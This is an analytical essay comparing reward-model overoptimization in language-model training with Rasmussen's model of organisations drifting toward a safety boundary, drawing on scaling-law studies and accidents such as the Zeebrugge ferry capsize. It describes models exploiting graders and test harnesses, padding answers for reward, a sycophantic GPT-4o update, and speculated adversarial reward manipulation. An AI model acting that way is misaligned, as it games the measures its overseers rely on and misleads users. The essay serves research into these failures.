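# Smooth Reward Curves and Sharp Safety Boundaries as Evidence About Dangerous Overoptimization

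## Optimizing a proxy and migrating toward a safety boundary

Overoptimization is a failure of training in which an AI system keeps getting better at a measurable substitute for a goal while getting worse at the goal itself. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In language models, measured quality usually rises with training, peaks and then declines gradually. An older model from safety research, by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, describes systems that drift under pressure, which can end in an accident such as a ferry capsizing. The two patterns are similar, but it is less clear whether the gradual decline in language models tells us anything about sudden, rare or disastrous failures of AI systems. That depends on what is measured in each case.

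### Training against a stand-in for human judgement

Developers who want a chatbot to be helpful cannot have people read every answer it produces during training. Instead, they have people pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those picks. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* (2022) describes this number as a proxy objective, which is quick to compute, whereas careful human checking is slow.

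Training maximises a score called the proxy reward. To find out whether the proxy has gone wrong, an experimenter needs another score to treat as the truth, called the gold reward. Human labels would be the natural choice, but collecting enough of them to produce a clean curve is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of humans and trained other reward models to imitate it. The large model's scores are the truth only by stipulation, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this setup also leaves out the gap between the labels people give and what they actually want.

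Two common ways to raise the proxy reward are best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted model then writes the next batch, so changes can accumulate over successive rounds and move the model far from its starting point.

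KL divergence measures how far. Write π for the trained model and π₀ for the starting model. Then

D(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(y) − log π₀(y)], with the answers y drawn from π.

To calculate the divergence, one samples answers from the trained model, divides each answer's probability under that model by its probability under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If a model now gives only answers from a set that the starting model produced 1% of the time, and their relative odds are unchanged, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. For best-of-n, it is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.6 nats for four draws. In settings such as summarization, OpenAI could typically reach about 10 nats with reinforcement learning before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats by best-of-n would take around 60,000 draws per prompt.

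Developers watch this KL divergence during training, and Nathan Lambert, in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model. The same KL value doesn't mean the same thing for reinforcement learning and best-of-n, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL for the same gain. A small KL value also doesn't guarantee a small change in behaviour. Gao and colleagues point out that a tiny but well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

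Many training recipes subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the model near its starting point, but this is becoming less common. In *Lecture 10* of the accompanying course, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for tool-using agents that drop the penalty, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, and adds that rewards that a program can verify are much less prone to overoptimization than learned reward models. Models can still exploit such rewards, and in *Lecture 9* Lambert describes models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of solving the task.

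### When the proxy and the goal part company

Overoptimization is optimizing the proxy reward past the point at which the gold reward starts to fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines it as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers true reward, which excludes cases where the proxy only exaggerates real progress. It also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. An overoptimized model still gets high proxy reward on new prompts, but the proxy doesn't quite measure the right thing.

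In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score on a rubric, a checklist of criteria for a good answer. On medical questions, proxy and gold rose together until about training step 240, when gold peaked at 31.2%. By step 600 the proxy had reached 72%, 44 points above gold, which puts gold at roughly 28%, about three points below its peak. On science questions gold fell much further, dropping 22 points from its peak within the same 600 steps.

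Whether optimizing a flawed proxy lowers real quality depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the kind of answer that optimization seeks out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes, but its claim that too much training with a flawed scoring system will eventually lower real quality is too strong as a universal rule. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a counterexample in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. This proxy scores every answer wrongly but ranks them all correctly, so picking the top-scoring answer can never do systematic harm.

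Length is a common example of a reward model error that training exploits. Average users tend to prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. The reward model learns this preference from their choices, and the language model then earns reward by padding its answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that this kind of training relied to a surprising extent on making answers longer. According to the summary in *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), rewarding only length reproduced most of the improvement from this training.

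A newer model shows the effect on one benchmark but not on another. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a learned reward model. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, its average answer grew from 737 tokens (word pieces) to 1,993, and its score dropped from 40.1 to 33.9. When they scaled the reward down for long answers, the same model scored 44.1 with 859 tokens, so the extra length was not improving quality on this benchmark. On Arena-Hard, however, the score of the model with longer answers rose from 66.6 to 85.8. The larger Qwen3-8B improved on both benchmarks while its answers also grew much longer. These before-and-after figures do not trace a curve, and whether they count as overoptimization depends on which benchmark one treats as gold.

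Reward hacking means getting a high proxy reward by exploiting a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the intended task, for instance by repeating rare tokens that raise the score. The term can apply to a single answer, whereas overoptimization describes how the gold reward changes as optimization continues, usually plotted as an average over many answers.

### Rasmussen's drift toward the boundary

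Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described work as movement inside a space with three limits. The firm goes out of business if it crosses the first, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second. The third is the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance", or safety boundary, beyond which people may lose control of a hazardous process and an accident may follow. Staff look for ways to save effort and managers press for lower costs, and together these pressures push work away from the first two limits and toward the third. People also vary how they do their jobs from day to day, which Rasmussen likened to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. One of his cases is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, where people in different parts of a shipping company had each been trying to run their own part of the operation more cheaply, and none of them could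 see the combined effect.

### The analogy, and the doubt about it

Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison of this model with reward-model overoptimization. In the natural analogy, optimization pressure corresponds to the gradient that moves the system, the proxy reward to the savings that managers can see, KL divergence to the distance drifted from earlier practice, and the fall in gold reward to passing the safety boundary.

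Part of the analogy between optimizing a proxy and migrating toward a safety boundary fits well. In both cases, nobody aims at the bad outcome, and the signal people follow keeps improving while things get worse. For example, the GPT-4o update of April 2025 made the model validate nearly anything a user said, including one user's belief that they were a god and a prophet. By Lambert's account, offline benchmarks had looked good and test users had preferred the new version; expert testers said it felt off, but no check before release tracked flattery.

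OpenAI shipped that update on April 25 and withdrew it on April 28, but a capsizing can't be undone. More generally, quality declines gradually past the peak of a reward curve, while in Rasmussen's model an accident can happen on an otherwise ordinary day.

The contrast between smooth reward curves and sharp safety boundaries may mean that overoptimizing a language model is more forgiving than running a shipping line too cheaply. A developer who overshoots the peak would then lose a few points of quality and could go back to an earlier version. Alternatively, the curve may plot a quantity in which an accident would barely show up, so a developer could watch it closely and get no warning. The curve's shape alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Gao and colleagues thought it plausible that systems capable of actively manipulating their reward would bring "phase changes" that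 break the smooth trends.

### Four meanings of "sharp"

"Sharp" has at least four meanings, and evidence against one may be irrelevant to the others, so it is not enough to call one boundary smooth and the other sharp.

A *jump* is a change in value with no intermediate values. A grader that marks a program only as pass or fail produces jumps, since editing one character can change the mark from 1 to 0.

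A *steep change* passes through the intermediate values, but quickly compared with the interval between checks. For example, an exploit might spread from 2% of a model's answers to 90% over thirty training steps. Someone who tests the model at every step would see a climb, while someone who tests it every two hundred steps would see what looks like a jump. Whether a change is steep in this sense depends partly on how often someone tests the model.

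In a *threshold effect*, a small change in some condition switches the final outcome from one kind to another. A ship rights itself if it heels to just short of its limit, but rolls over if it heels slightly further. The hull moves continuously in both cases, but its final position changes abruptly once the heel passes the limit.

An *irreversible change* is one that returning to the earlier settings does not undo. If an AI agent deletes the only copy of a file, reloading last week's version of the agent does not bring the file back. Irreversible changes can also be slow. A language may die out gradually over three generations, and restoring the old school timetable will not revive it.

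Rasmussen's text contains at least three of these ideas. He makes the accident conditional on the crossing being irreversible, he worries about redesigns that make the transition to loss of control "more abrupt", and he describes how ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour can release an accident for which others have set the stage. A system could satisfy any one of these claims without satisfying the others.

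None of the four indicates a failure's severity, meaning the size of the loss. A failure can be both gradual and severe. For example, a chemical plant that leaks into the groundwater for ten years can poison a town without a single abrupt event. A sudden change can also do almost no harm, as when a chatbot switches overnight from paragraphs to bullet points.

Rarity, meaning how often a failure occurs per answer or per year of operation, is also a separate property. One of Rasmussen's diagrams plots the frequency of accidents against the magnitude of the loss. Large losses sit at the rare end of that diagram, but the line through it describes what a mature society will accept. A loss is not rare merely because it is large. Nuclear meltdowns, for example, are rare because people have gone to great lengths to prevent them.

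For AI systems, too, "catastrophic" needs a fixed reference point. Catastrophic performance here means results far worse than if nobody had deployed the system. That baseline is much lower than the performance of the best version the developers could have shipped. Qwen3-4B did worse on AlpacaEval after training than before, and users could fairly complain about reading 1,993 tokens where 737 would do, but this is far from catastrophic.

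## The smooth decline in measured reward curves

Most later work on reward curves builds on the experiments of Gao and colleagues. They started from GPT-3 models that had already learned to follow instructions by imitating human demonstrations. The model they optimized had 1.2 billion parameters, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters supplied the gold reward. To make training data for the proxies, they sampled pairs of answers to the same prompt and labeled the one with the higher gold reward as better. They trained the proxies on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept another 10,000 for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues left out two smaller proxies because they did barely better than chance and didn't fit the trend.

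Reward scores have no natural zero, so Gao and colleagues shifted them to make the starting model average 0. They also scaled the gold reward to have a standard deviation of 1. They then optimized against each proxy, by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning. As the KL divergence grew, the average gold reward rose, peaked and then fell.

### Two formulas and their peaks

Write d for the square root of the KL divergence and R for the average gold reward. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit their curves:

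Best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a determines how fast the gold reward climbs at first, and b determines how strongly the curve bends down. Each method has its own values of a and b. Larger proxies have a smaller b, and b changes smoothly with proxy size, so researchers can estimate the peak gold reward for a proxy of a new size.

Both curves peak where their slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). The gold reward falls back to the starting model's score at d = a/b, where a − bd = 0. This is twice the distance at the peak and, since the KL divergence is d squared, four times the KL divergence there.

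For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b log d. The gold reward peaks where the slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1), and its value there is b times d. It returns to its starting value at d = exp(a/b), which is e (about 2.72) times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak.

Suppose best-of-n has a = 1 and b = 0.2, values chosen only for easy arithmetic. The gold reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 draws per prompt. With 60,000 draws, the most that Gao and colleagues tried, d is about 3.16 and the gold reward is 1.16, 7% below the peak. Returning to the starting score would require d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take around 200 billion draws. For a proxy this good, nearly all of the decline in the formula would take more draws than anyone could run. With a worse proxy, the decline is within reach. If b = 0.5, the peak comes at 1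 nat and the gain is gone by 4 nats, or about 150 draws.

The share of the peak gain that is left depends only on how far past the peak one goes, and not on a or b:

| KL divergence, as a multiple of its value at the peak | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 98% |
| 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 7.4 | far below the starting score | 0% |

Someone who overshoots the peak by half therefore loses very little reward. But any smooth curve is flat at its top, so the small loss just past the peak follows from the choice of formula and isn't a separate discovery about language models.

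The formulas describe the middle of the curve, and neither can hold everywhere. The one for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge can't be right. They tried versions with a finite slope, but one extrapolated worse and the other needed an extra coefficient. At the far end, both formulas fall without limit, and Gao and colleagues write of "unbounded loss of utility" in the limit of optimization. But their own gold reward can't fall without limit, because there are only finitely many answers of a given maximum length, and the average can't go below the lowest gold reward among them.

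The effect of training data in these experiments was not smooth. Proxies of every size stayed close to chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and more data helped only beyond that number. A plot of gold reward against KL for a single proxy doesn't show this threshold, because it doesn't vary the amount of training data.

### What a good fit rules out

Each formula gives a continuous curve with one peak for any values of a and b, so it cannot represent a jump. If the average gold reward had dropped by half a standard deviation between two neighbouring measurements, the curve would have missed the points on one side of the drop or the other. A close fit is therefore evidence that the average had no large jump within the measured range. The curve continues smoothly beyond that range regardless of what the model would do there.

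Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The new points followed the formula's prediction, and the average reward did not collapse between 6 and 10 nats. The researchers also extrapolated the reinforcement learning curves from low KL to higher KL, but they claim a true advance prediction only for best-of-n.

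However, best-of-n could hardly have produced a jump. It keeps the answer with the highest proxy reward, so after 1,000 draws, one more changes the pick only if the new answer beats all the others, which has a probability of 1 in 1,001. The average gold reward over many prompts can then move by at most a thousandth of the gap between the best and the worst gold reward, no matter how badly the proxy misjudges the new answer. Even another tenth of a nat, which at this point means about 10% more draws, changes fewer than one pick in ten. If the proxy had a disastrous flaw, it would affect a gradually growing share of prompts, and the curve would still be smooth. The gold reward on any single prompt changes much less smoothly, as a sample in the appendix of Gao and colleagues' paper illustrates.

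Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a smooth reward curve, because a single update changes the weights used to produce every answer. Its smooth curves are therefore more informative than curves that are guaranteed to be smooth, although the algorithm may account for part of the smoothness. Gao and colleagues used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), which is designed to limit how far the model moves in each update.

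The shape of the curve past the measured range depends on answers that rarely appeared within it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four possible shapes for the true reward as optimization increases: a steady rise, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and an immediate decline. It states a theorem that best-of-n and similar methods allow no other shape for any bounded true reward. The theorem seems too strong. Suppose that an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy reward is in the bottom half, or in the top 1% but not the top 0.01%, and a true reward of 0 otherwise. The average true reward then falls from 0.51 with one draw to 0.07 with six, rises to 0.94 with 500, and falls below 0.01 with 50,000.

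No real reward model is likely to have exactly these bands. In this contrived example, the curve looks excellent at 500 draws because they include an answer from the top 0.01% only about 5% of the time. The curve is smooth throughout, even as it falls toward almost total failure with more draws.

### Four kinds of Goodhart's law

Gao and colleagues explained why the gold reward peaks using a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, which divides Goodhart's law into four kinds: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

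Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus an independent random error. Choosing answers with a high proxy reward then partly means choosing answers with lucky errors. If the gold reward and the error both follow normal distributions, the share of the proxy's gain that is real equals

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(error)).

With equal variances, an answer that scores 2 points above average on the proxy is on average only 1 point better. The gold reward still rises with the proxy reward, but more slowly. Since the measured gold reward eventually fell, this kind of noise can't fully explain the decline unless the errors follow a quite different distribution.

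In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the model toward answers unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a preference for longer answers may be right only within the training data. Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to cause most of the decline, and they connect it with the coefficient b. On this reading, b shrinks as proxies get larger because larger proxies score unfamiliar answers more accurately.

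Causal Goodhart occurs when the proxy rewards a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer adds no information. In these experiments, causal Goodhart would look much like regressional Goodhart, so the curves aren't enough to distinguish the two. The link between each kind of Goodhart and the coefficients is an interpretation, because Gao and colleagues ran no experiment that removed one kind to see how the curve changed.

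In adversarial Goodhart, the model actively manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues did not expect to see this, because their models were too weak to do it, and they advised caution about extrapolating the curves to models that could. They also suggested that adversarial effects may bring phase changes. This is a conjecture about systems they didn't test, though they cite Pan and colleagues, who found phase transitions in some other reinforcement learning settings.

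I think this exclusion matters more than the closeness of the fit. In the other three kinds, the proxy has some fixed errors that optimization gradually uncovers, so one would expect a roughly gradual decline. A model that worked out how its grader operates could change its behaviour on many prompts at once. The curves include no such cases, so they are not evidence that this change would be gradual.

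If extremal Goodhart causes most of the decline, the natural remedy is to collect fresh comparisons on the model's new answers and retrain the proxy. Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies for k such rounds, assuming that a and b stay the same and that the distances add up:

R = d(a − b log d + b log k).

This moves the peak k times further out, although they expected the formula to break down if the rounds became too short. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated rounds on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark with simulated human feedback. Overoptimization tended to shrink from one round to the next, but with some ways of starting each round, the model often failed to recover from early overoptimization. So even with repeated rounds, a smooth decline is not always easy to reverse by continuing with a better proxy.

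### Curves without a separate reward model

By 2024 many developers had moved to methods that skip the reward model and train the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether these methods overoptimize too. They trained Pythia models with 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. For each combination of model size and method, they tried seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the model near its starting point. In place of a gold reward, they used the model's win rate against the dataset's reference summaries, as judged by GPT-4.

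The win rate again rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. With the looser constraints, the 6.9B models peaked after about a quarter of a pass through the data and then declined. The 1B model declined almost immediately. But the 6.9B model trained with IPO showed little or no decline, so a decline isn't inevitable within the range people train over.

A model can overoptimize a proxy that nobody trained. Rafailov and colleagues argue that this happens because the preference data cover only a tiny share of possible answers and leave the rest unconstrained, an explanation close to extremal Goodhart. In their smallest example, a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. The DPO loss is equally low for a model that splits its answers evenly between A and B and for one that always gives the third answer, which no one has rated.

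Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues to the win rates, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well. The data are evidently not precise enough to tell the two formulas apart, even though they predict quite different declines. At four times the KL divergence of the peak, the best-of-n formula has lost all of the peak gain, while the reinforcement learning formula keeps 61% of it. The imprecision is partly due to noise, since each win rate rests on 256 prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points near 50%. A sudden drop of two or three points would be invisible in such a plot, and so would a small second peak.

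### A larger study in 2026

In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias reported a much larger version of the original experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, using a 70B gold reward model and proxies with 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. They studied how the achievable gold reward depends on M, the number of comparisons the proxy has learned from, a relationship Gao and colleagues had found hard to describe cleanly. M ranged from 600 to 300,000. They evaluated each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, using best-of-n up to n = 8,192, or about 8 nats.

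Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the KL divergence may not exceed K nats, even perfect selection can raise the average by at most σ√(2K). This is a straight line in d, which helps explain why d is a more natural unit than the KL itself. The data impose a separate ceiling. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws lies roughly σ√(2 log 2M) above the average. The gain can't exceed the lower of the two ceilings, so up to constants it grows like

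√min(log M, K).

If the data are the bottleneck, progress is slow, because going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √log M by only about 1.4. The formula also implies, as a rule of thumb, that the KL limit K should grow in proportion to log M. A looser limit risks overoptimization, and a tighter one wastes data.

To test the dependence on M, Aouad and colleagues trained ten versions of the 0.6B proxy on different amounts of data and recorded the highest gold reward that each could reach. A straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80% for √M and 57% for M. The difference between √log M and log M was not statistically significant for this proxy, but √log M was significantly better for the two larger proxies, which were trained on clean labels. The √log M fit also held when they replaced best-of-n with an idealized form of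 reinforcement learning that reweights the same 8,192 answers. The real gold rewards were visibly non-normal in the four prompts they examined, so the law seems to hold despite some departure from the theory.

Aouad and colleagues' law describes the height of the peak in gold reward, so its R² of 0.99 is not strong new support for a smooth decline after the peak. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold reward across values of n and fitted only that number. Their theory doesn't establish a decline either, since a gold reward that levels off at the ceiling satisfies the bound just as well as one that falls. They write in general terms that performance "can plateau or degrade". For four versions of the 0.6B proxy, they also plot the average gold and proxy gains against n up to 8,192, but they fit no formula to these curves and don't discuss whether the gold reward falls or levels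 off past its peak.

### Other replications, and human judges

Several other recent experiments do show a fall. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) repeated the reinforcement learning experiment with newer models, using an 8B Llama 3 model as the gold reward model and the much smaller TinyLlama as the proxy. Overoptimization appeared again, and it began earlier when the proxy was trained on a smaller dataset and was less accurate.

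*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) ran best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, and scored the chosen solutions by whether they were correct. For several reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as n increased. This result gives some reason to doubt that the decline is an artefact of using one reward model to judge another.

Experiments with a shorter range can easily miss the fall. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), for example, compared reward models using best-of-n up to n = 405, or 5 nats. With the coefficients of the earlier example, the gold reward peaks at 6.25 nats, so this experiment would have ended while it was still rising. The 5 nats comes from the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, which is strictly an upper bound, as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) notes. Even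 a rising gold score isn't always reassuring. *CriticHack* (2026) describes robots whose task success goes up while one specific kind of failure becomes more common.

These experiments differ in their tasks, judges and ranges. The average often falls after a peak, but the rate of decline varies between experiments. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* warns against fitting a single law across incompatible studies, and that seems right here.

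There is less evidence about what people would think of the answers. Rafailov and colleagues mention user studies that also found overoptimization, so the effect isn't confined to artificial judges. The most detailed recent work with human ratings covers only the very beginning of the curve. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated. They used one rater's scores, or GPT-4o's, as the proxy, gave more weight to the texts the proxy favoured, and calculated how the other raters' average rating changed.

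For slight reweighting, they proved that the human gain is approximately A d + B d², in the notation used here. This is the best-of-n formula with A in place of a and −B in place of b. It follows from a mathematical expansion that holds near the starting point for almost any proxy and any set of ratings, without special facts about language models. A good fit at low KL is therefore weak evidence for any particular claim. The fit at 10 nats is more impressive, since no expansion of this kind guarantees it.

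The prediction worked well where Choi and colleagues checked it. For the summaries, the average human gain was 0.215 points on the rating scale, and the average forecast error was 0.017. But they checked only up to a KL of 0.10 nats, and best-of-n with two draws already uses 0.19. They take a negative B to mean that the gain is slowing, and they expressly decline to read it as a forecast of an eventual fall. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO, which realized about half the gain that ideal reweighting would have given at the same KL, but they measured that gain with a second reward model instead of human ratings.

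Measuring the declining side of the curve with human judges would take about 2,500 independent judgements per point, or 30,000 for a dozen points, to get a standard error of one percentage point in a win rate near 50%.

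## How sharp the safety boundary is in Rasmussen's model

Rasmussen's 1997 paper gives no formula for how fast safety deteriorates near the boundary, and no data from which to derive one. He argues from accident investigations, field studies and diagrams, so any claim about how sharp the boundary is has to rest on his wording and the accidents he describes. Both suggest that work approaches the boundary gradually, and that what happens there varies greatly between systems.

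### Why work drifts

Rasmussen starts by observing that instructions never fully specify a job. The writer of a procedure usually thinks about one task at a time, while the person doing the work handles several at once, under conditions the writer couldn't foresee. Practically nobody follows the rules to the letter, which is why civil servants can strike by working to rule. People fill the gaps by trying things out, and these small experiments produce the variation that Rasmussen compares to Brownian motion.

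Random variation alone would not move work in any particular direction, but the pressures to save effort and money, which Rasmussen calls gradients, move it toward the safety boundary in steps that each look sensible.

Safety campaigns push the other way, an effect Rasmussen calls a counter gradient. He thinks it lasts only as long as the campaign keeps up the pressure. His diagram also shows the real safety boundary and, some way short of it, the boundary people perceive, with an error margin between the two. People can go only by the boundary they perceive, so if their perception of it shifts outward, they use up the margin without noticing.

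A simple calculation shows how such a drift can end in a sudden accident. Suppose each day's work deviates from usual practice by a normally distributed random amount with a standard deviation of 1, and crosses the boundary when the deviation toward it exceeds the remaining distance. These numbers are illustrative, as Rasmussen gives no such figures.

| Distance from usual practice to the boundary | Chance of crossing on a given day | Average wait for a crossing |
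|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 86 years |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2 years |
| 2 | 2.3% | 6 weeks |
| 1 | 16% | 6 days |

In this example, the chance of crossing the boundary rises continuously as the distance shrinks, but moving from a distance of 4 to 3 makes a crossing about 43 times as likely. Even then, the organisation has a 61% chance of getting through the next year without one, so its managers would probably conclude that the cheaper way of working is just as safe.

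### Recovery and hidden defences

Because Rasmussen requires the crossing to be irreversible, his model leaves room for a recovery zone between normal work and loss of control, where people still have time to notice and correct a mistake. For example, a driver whose wheels leave the road may be able to steer back if there is a wide grass verge, but not if the road runs along the edge of a cliff.

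Rasmussen uses the recovery zone to explain how a safety improvement can backfire. People adapt to new protection, as studies he cites found with anti-lock car brakes and separate bicycle paths. If they move closer to the boundary until the margin feels the same as before, they lose the extra distance, and their safety depends on how well they can recover.

For example, suppose better tyres let a car take a bend at 70 km/h instead of 60 before it slides, but give the driver half a second instead of two seconds to correct a slide. If drivers speed up until the bend feels the way it used to, they are as close to the limit as before but have a quarter of the time to recover. In Rasmussen's model, a redesign makes things worse only if it narrows the recovery zone or makes the loss of control more abrupt, and another redesign might do the opposite. The boundary's sharpness therefore depends on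 the particular system, and engineers can change it.

Layered defences make the boundary harder to see. Designers of hazardous plants install several protections so that no single failure leads to disaster. When one lapses, the others still work, and nothing visible happens. Suppose a plant has three independent defences, each of which fails on one occasion in a hundred. All three fail together on one occasion in a million. If two have lapsed unnoticed, disaster happens on one occasion in a hundred, although the plant looks the same from day to day.

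People can't locate the boundary by looking only at their own work. Whether a mechanic can safely skip a check depends on whether an inspector somewhere else has also skipped one. Rasmussen expects such defences to degenerate over time under steady cost pressure. After this long build-up of vulnerability, an ordinary variation in somebody's behaviour suddenly sets off an accident. He thinks another cause would very likely have set it off later if that one hadn't.

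### The Zeebrugge ferry

The *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a roll-on/roll-off ferry that vehicles drove onto through large doors in the hull, capsized off Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* gives the death toll as 193. The formal investigation in September 1987 had confirmed 188 of those deaths.

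Rasmussen drew the causes as a tree with two main branches. On one, equipment changes, overloaded trucks and excess passengers had impaired the ship's stability. On the other, the company had transferred the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais, and the crew had changed the docking procedure under time pressure. People concerned with ship design, cargo, passengers, harbours and schedules made these decisions.

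The court of inquiry found that the ship had put to sea with its inner and outer bow doors fully open, and that water poured onto the vehicle deck as the ship sped up, according to the minister's statement in Hansard (1987), the record of the British Parliament. The crewman responsible for closing the doors was asleep, which Engineering X's *Ro-ro passenger ferry safety* attributes to overwork. The ship was also low at the bow, and turning at speed added to its tilt. It quickly lurched to 30 degrees, then rolled onto its side.

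The encyclopedia article *MS Herald of Free Enterprise* describes tests investigators carried out afterwards. A moving ship sits lower in shallow water, which had reduced the clearance between the bow doors and the waterline to between 1.5 and 1.9 metres. At 18 knots, the bow wave was high enough to engulf the doors, which the article calls a "step change". At a lower speed and in deeper water, people on the car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them.

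This is a threshold effect, and it also shows a recovery zone disappearing. The crew could still correct the mistake of leaving the doors open while the ship was slow, but not once water was coming in. Water on a wide, undivided deck runs to the lower side and increases the tilt, which sends more water to that side. The exact threshold is less certain, because according to Engineering X the ship reached only 14 knots, and the critical speed would depend on the depth of the water and how low the bow lay.

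*The Capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, published by the marine insurer UK P&I Club, reports that the same company's ferries had left port with bow or stern doors open at least five times before the Herald capsized. Management learned of some of these incidents, but the captains of other ferries didn't hear about them. The company's standing orders didn't mention opening or closing the doors. Anyone who judged the practice only by its outcomes would have seen no capsizes in those earlier departures, but that didn't show that sailing with open doors was safe, because speed, depth, trim and loading also helped determine where the boundary was.

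### A slow drift and an instant break

*Why we need new accident models*, by the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, builds on Rasmussen's idea with the term "drift into failure", a slow movement toward the edge of what is safe. Dekker's main case is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed into the Pacific in 2000. The plane was an MD-80, in which a nut moves up and down a vertical screw to adjust the horizontal tail. The nut's threads carry about 5,000 pounds and wear away without enough grease.

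In the mid-1960s, the manufacturer recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. The interval was 700 hours by 1985, then rose to 1,000, 1,200, 1,600 and, by 1996, about 2,550. Each increase after 1985 was between 20% and 60%. Mechanics also checked the threads for wear by measuring how much the nut could move on the screw. The interval between these checks rose from 2,500 hours to about 9,550. Dekker says no one broke a rule, and that the regulator agreed to the longer intervals between wear checks.

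At the last check, in 1997, the movement was exactly at the limit of 0.040 inches. After a second, more favourable measurement, the airline put the aircraft back in service without replacing the parts. Three years later the assembly failed, and the aircraft instantly became uncontrollable. The loss of control was sudden, so when Dekker writes that accidents do not happen suddenly, he evidently means that their causes accumulate.

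The case is relevant because the threads wore down gradually, over thousands of hours, but the pilots could still adjust the tail for as long as the threads held. A record of how well the tail responded would probably have shown no problem until close to the end, while a record of thread wear might have given years of warning. Nobody kept a wear record because the airline didn't require it and the manufacturer had shown no interest. The readings were also unreliable, partly because the airline used a single homemade fixture that didn't meet the manufacturer's specifications.

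Dekker identifies an imbalance in feedback that helps explain this neglect. An airline learns at once how much money it saves by greasing a part less often, but the loss of safety is much harder to measure, and each safe landing seems to confirm that there was none. He also doubts that incident reports can provide the missing information in very safe industries, because the practices that lead to accidents have often become normal by the time the accidents happen. Mechanics who routinely greased the screw by headlamp, through an opening barely wide enough for one hand, did not consider it an incident.

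### Hospitals that go solid

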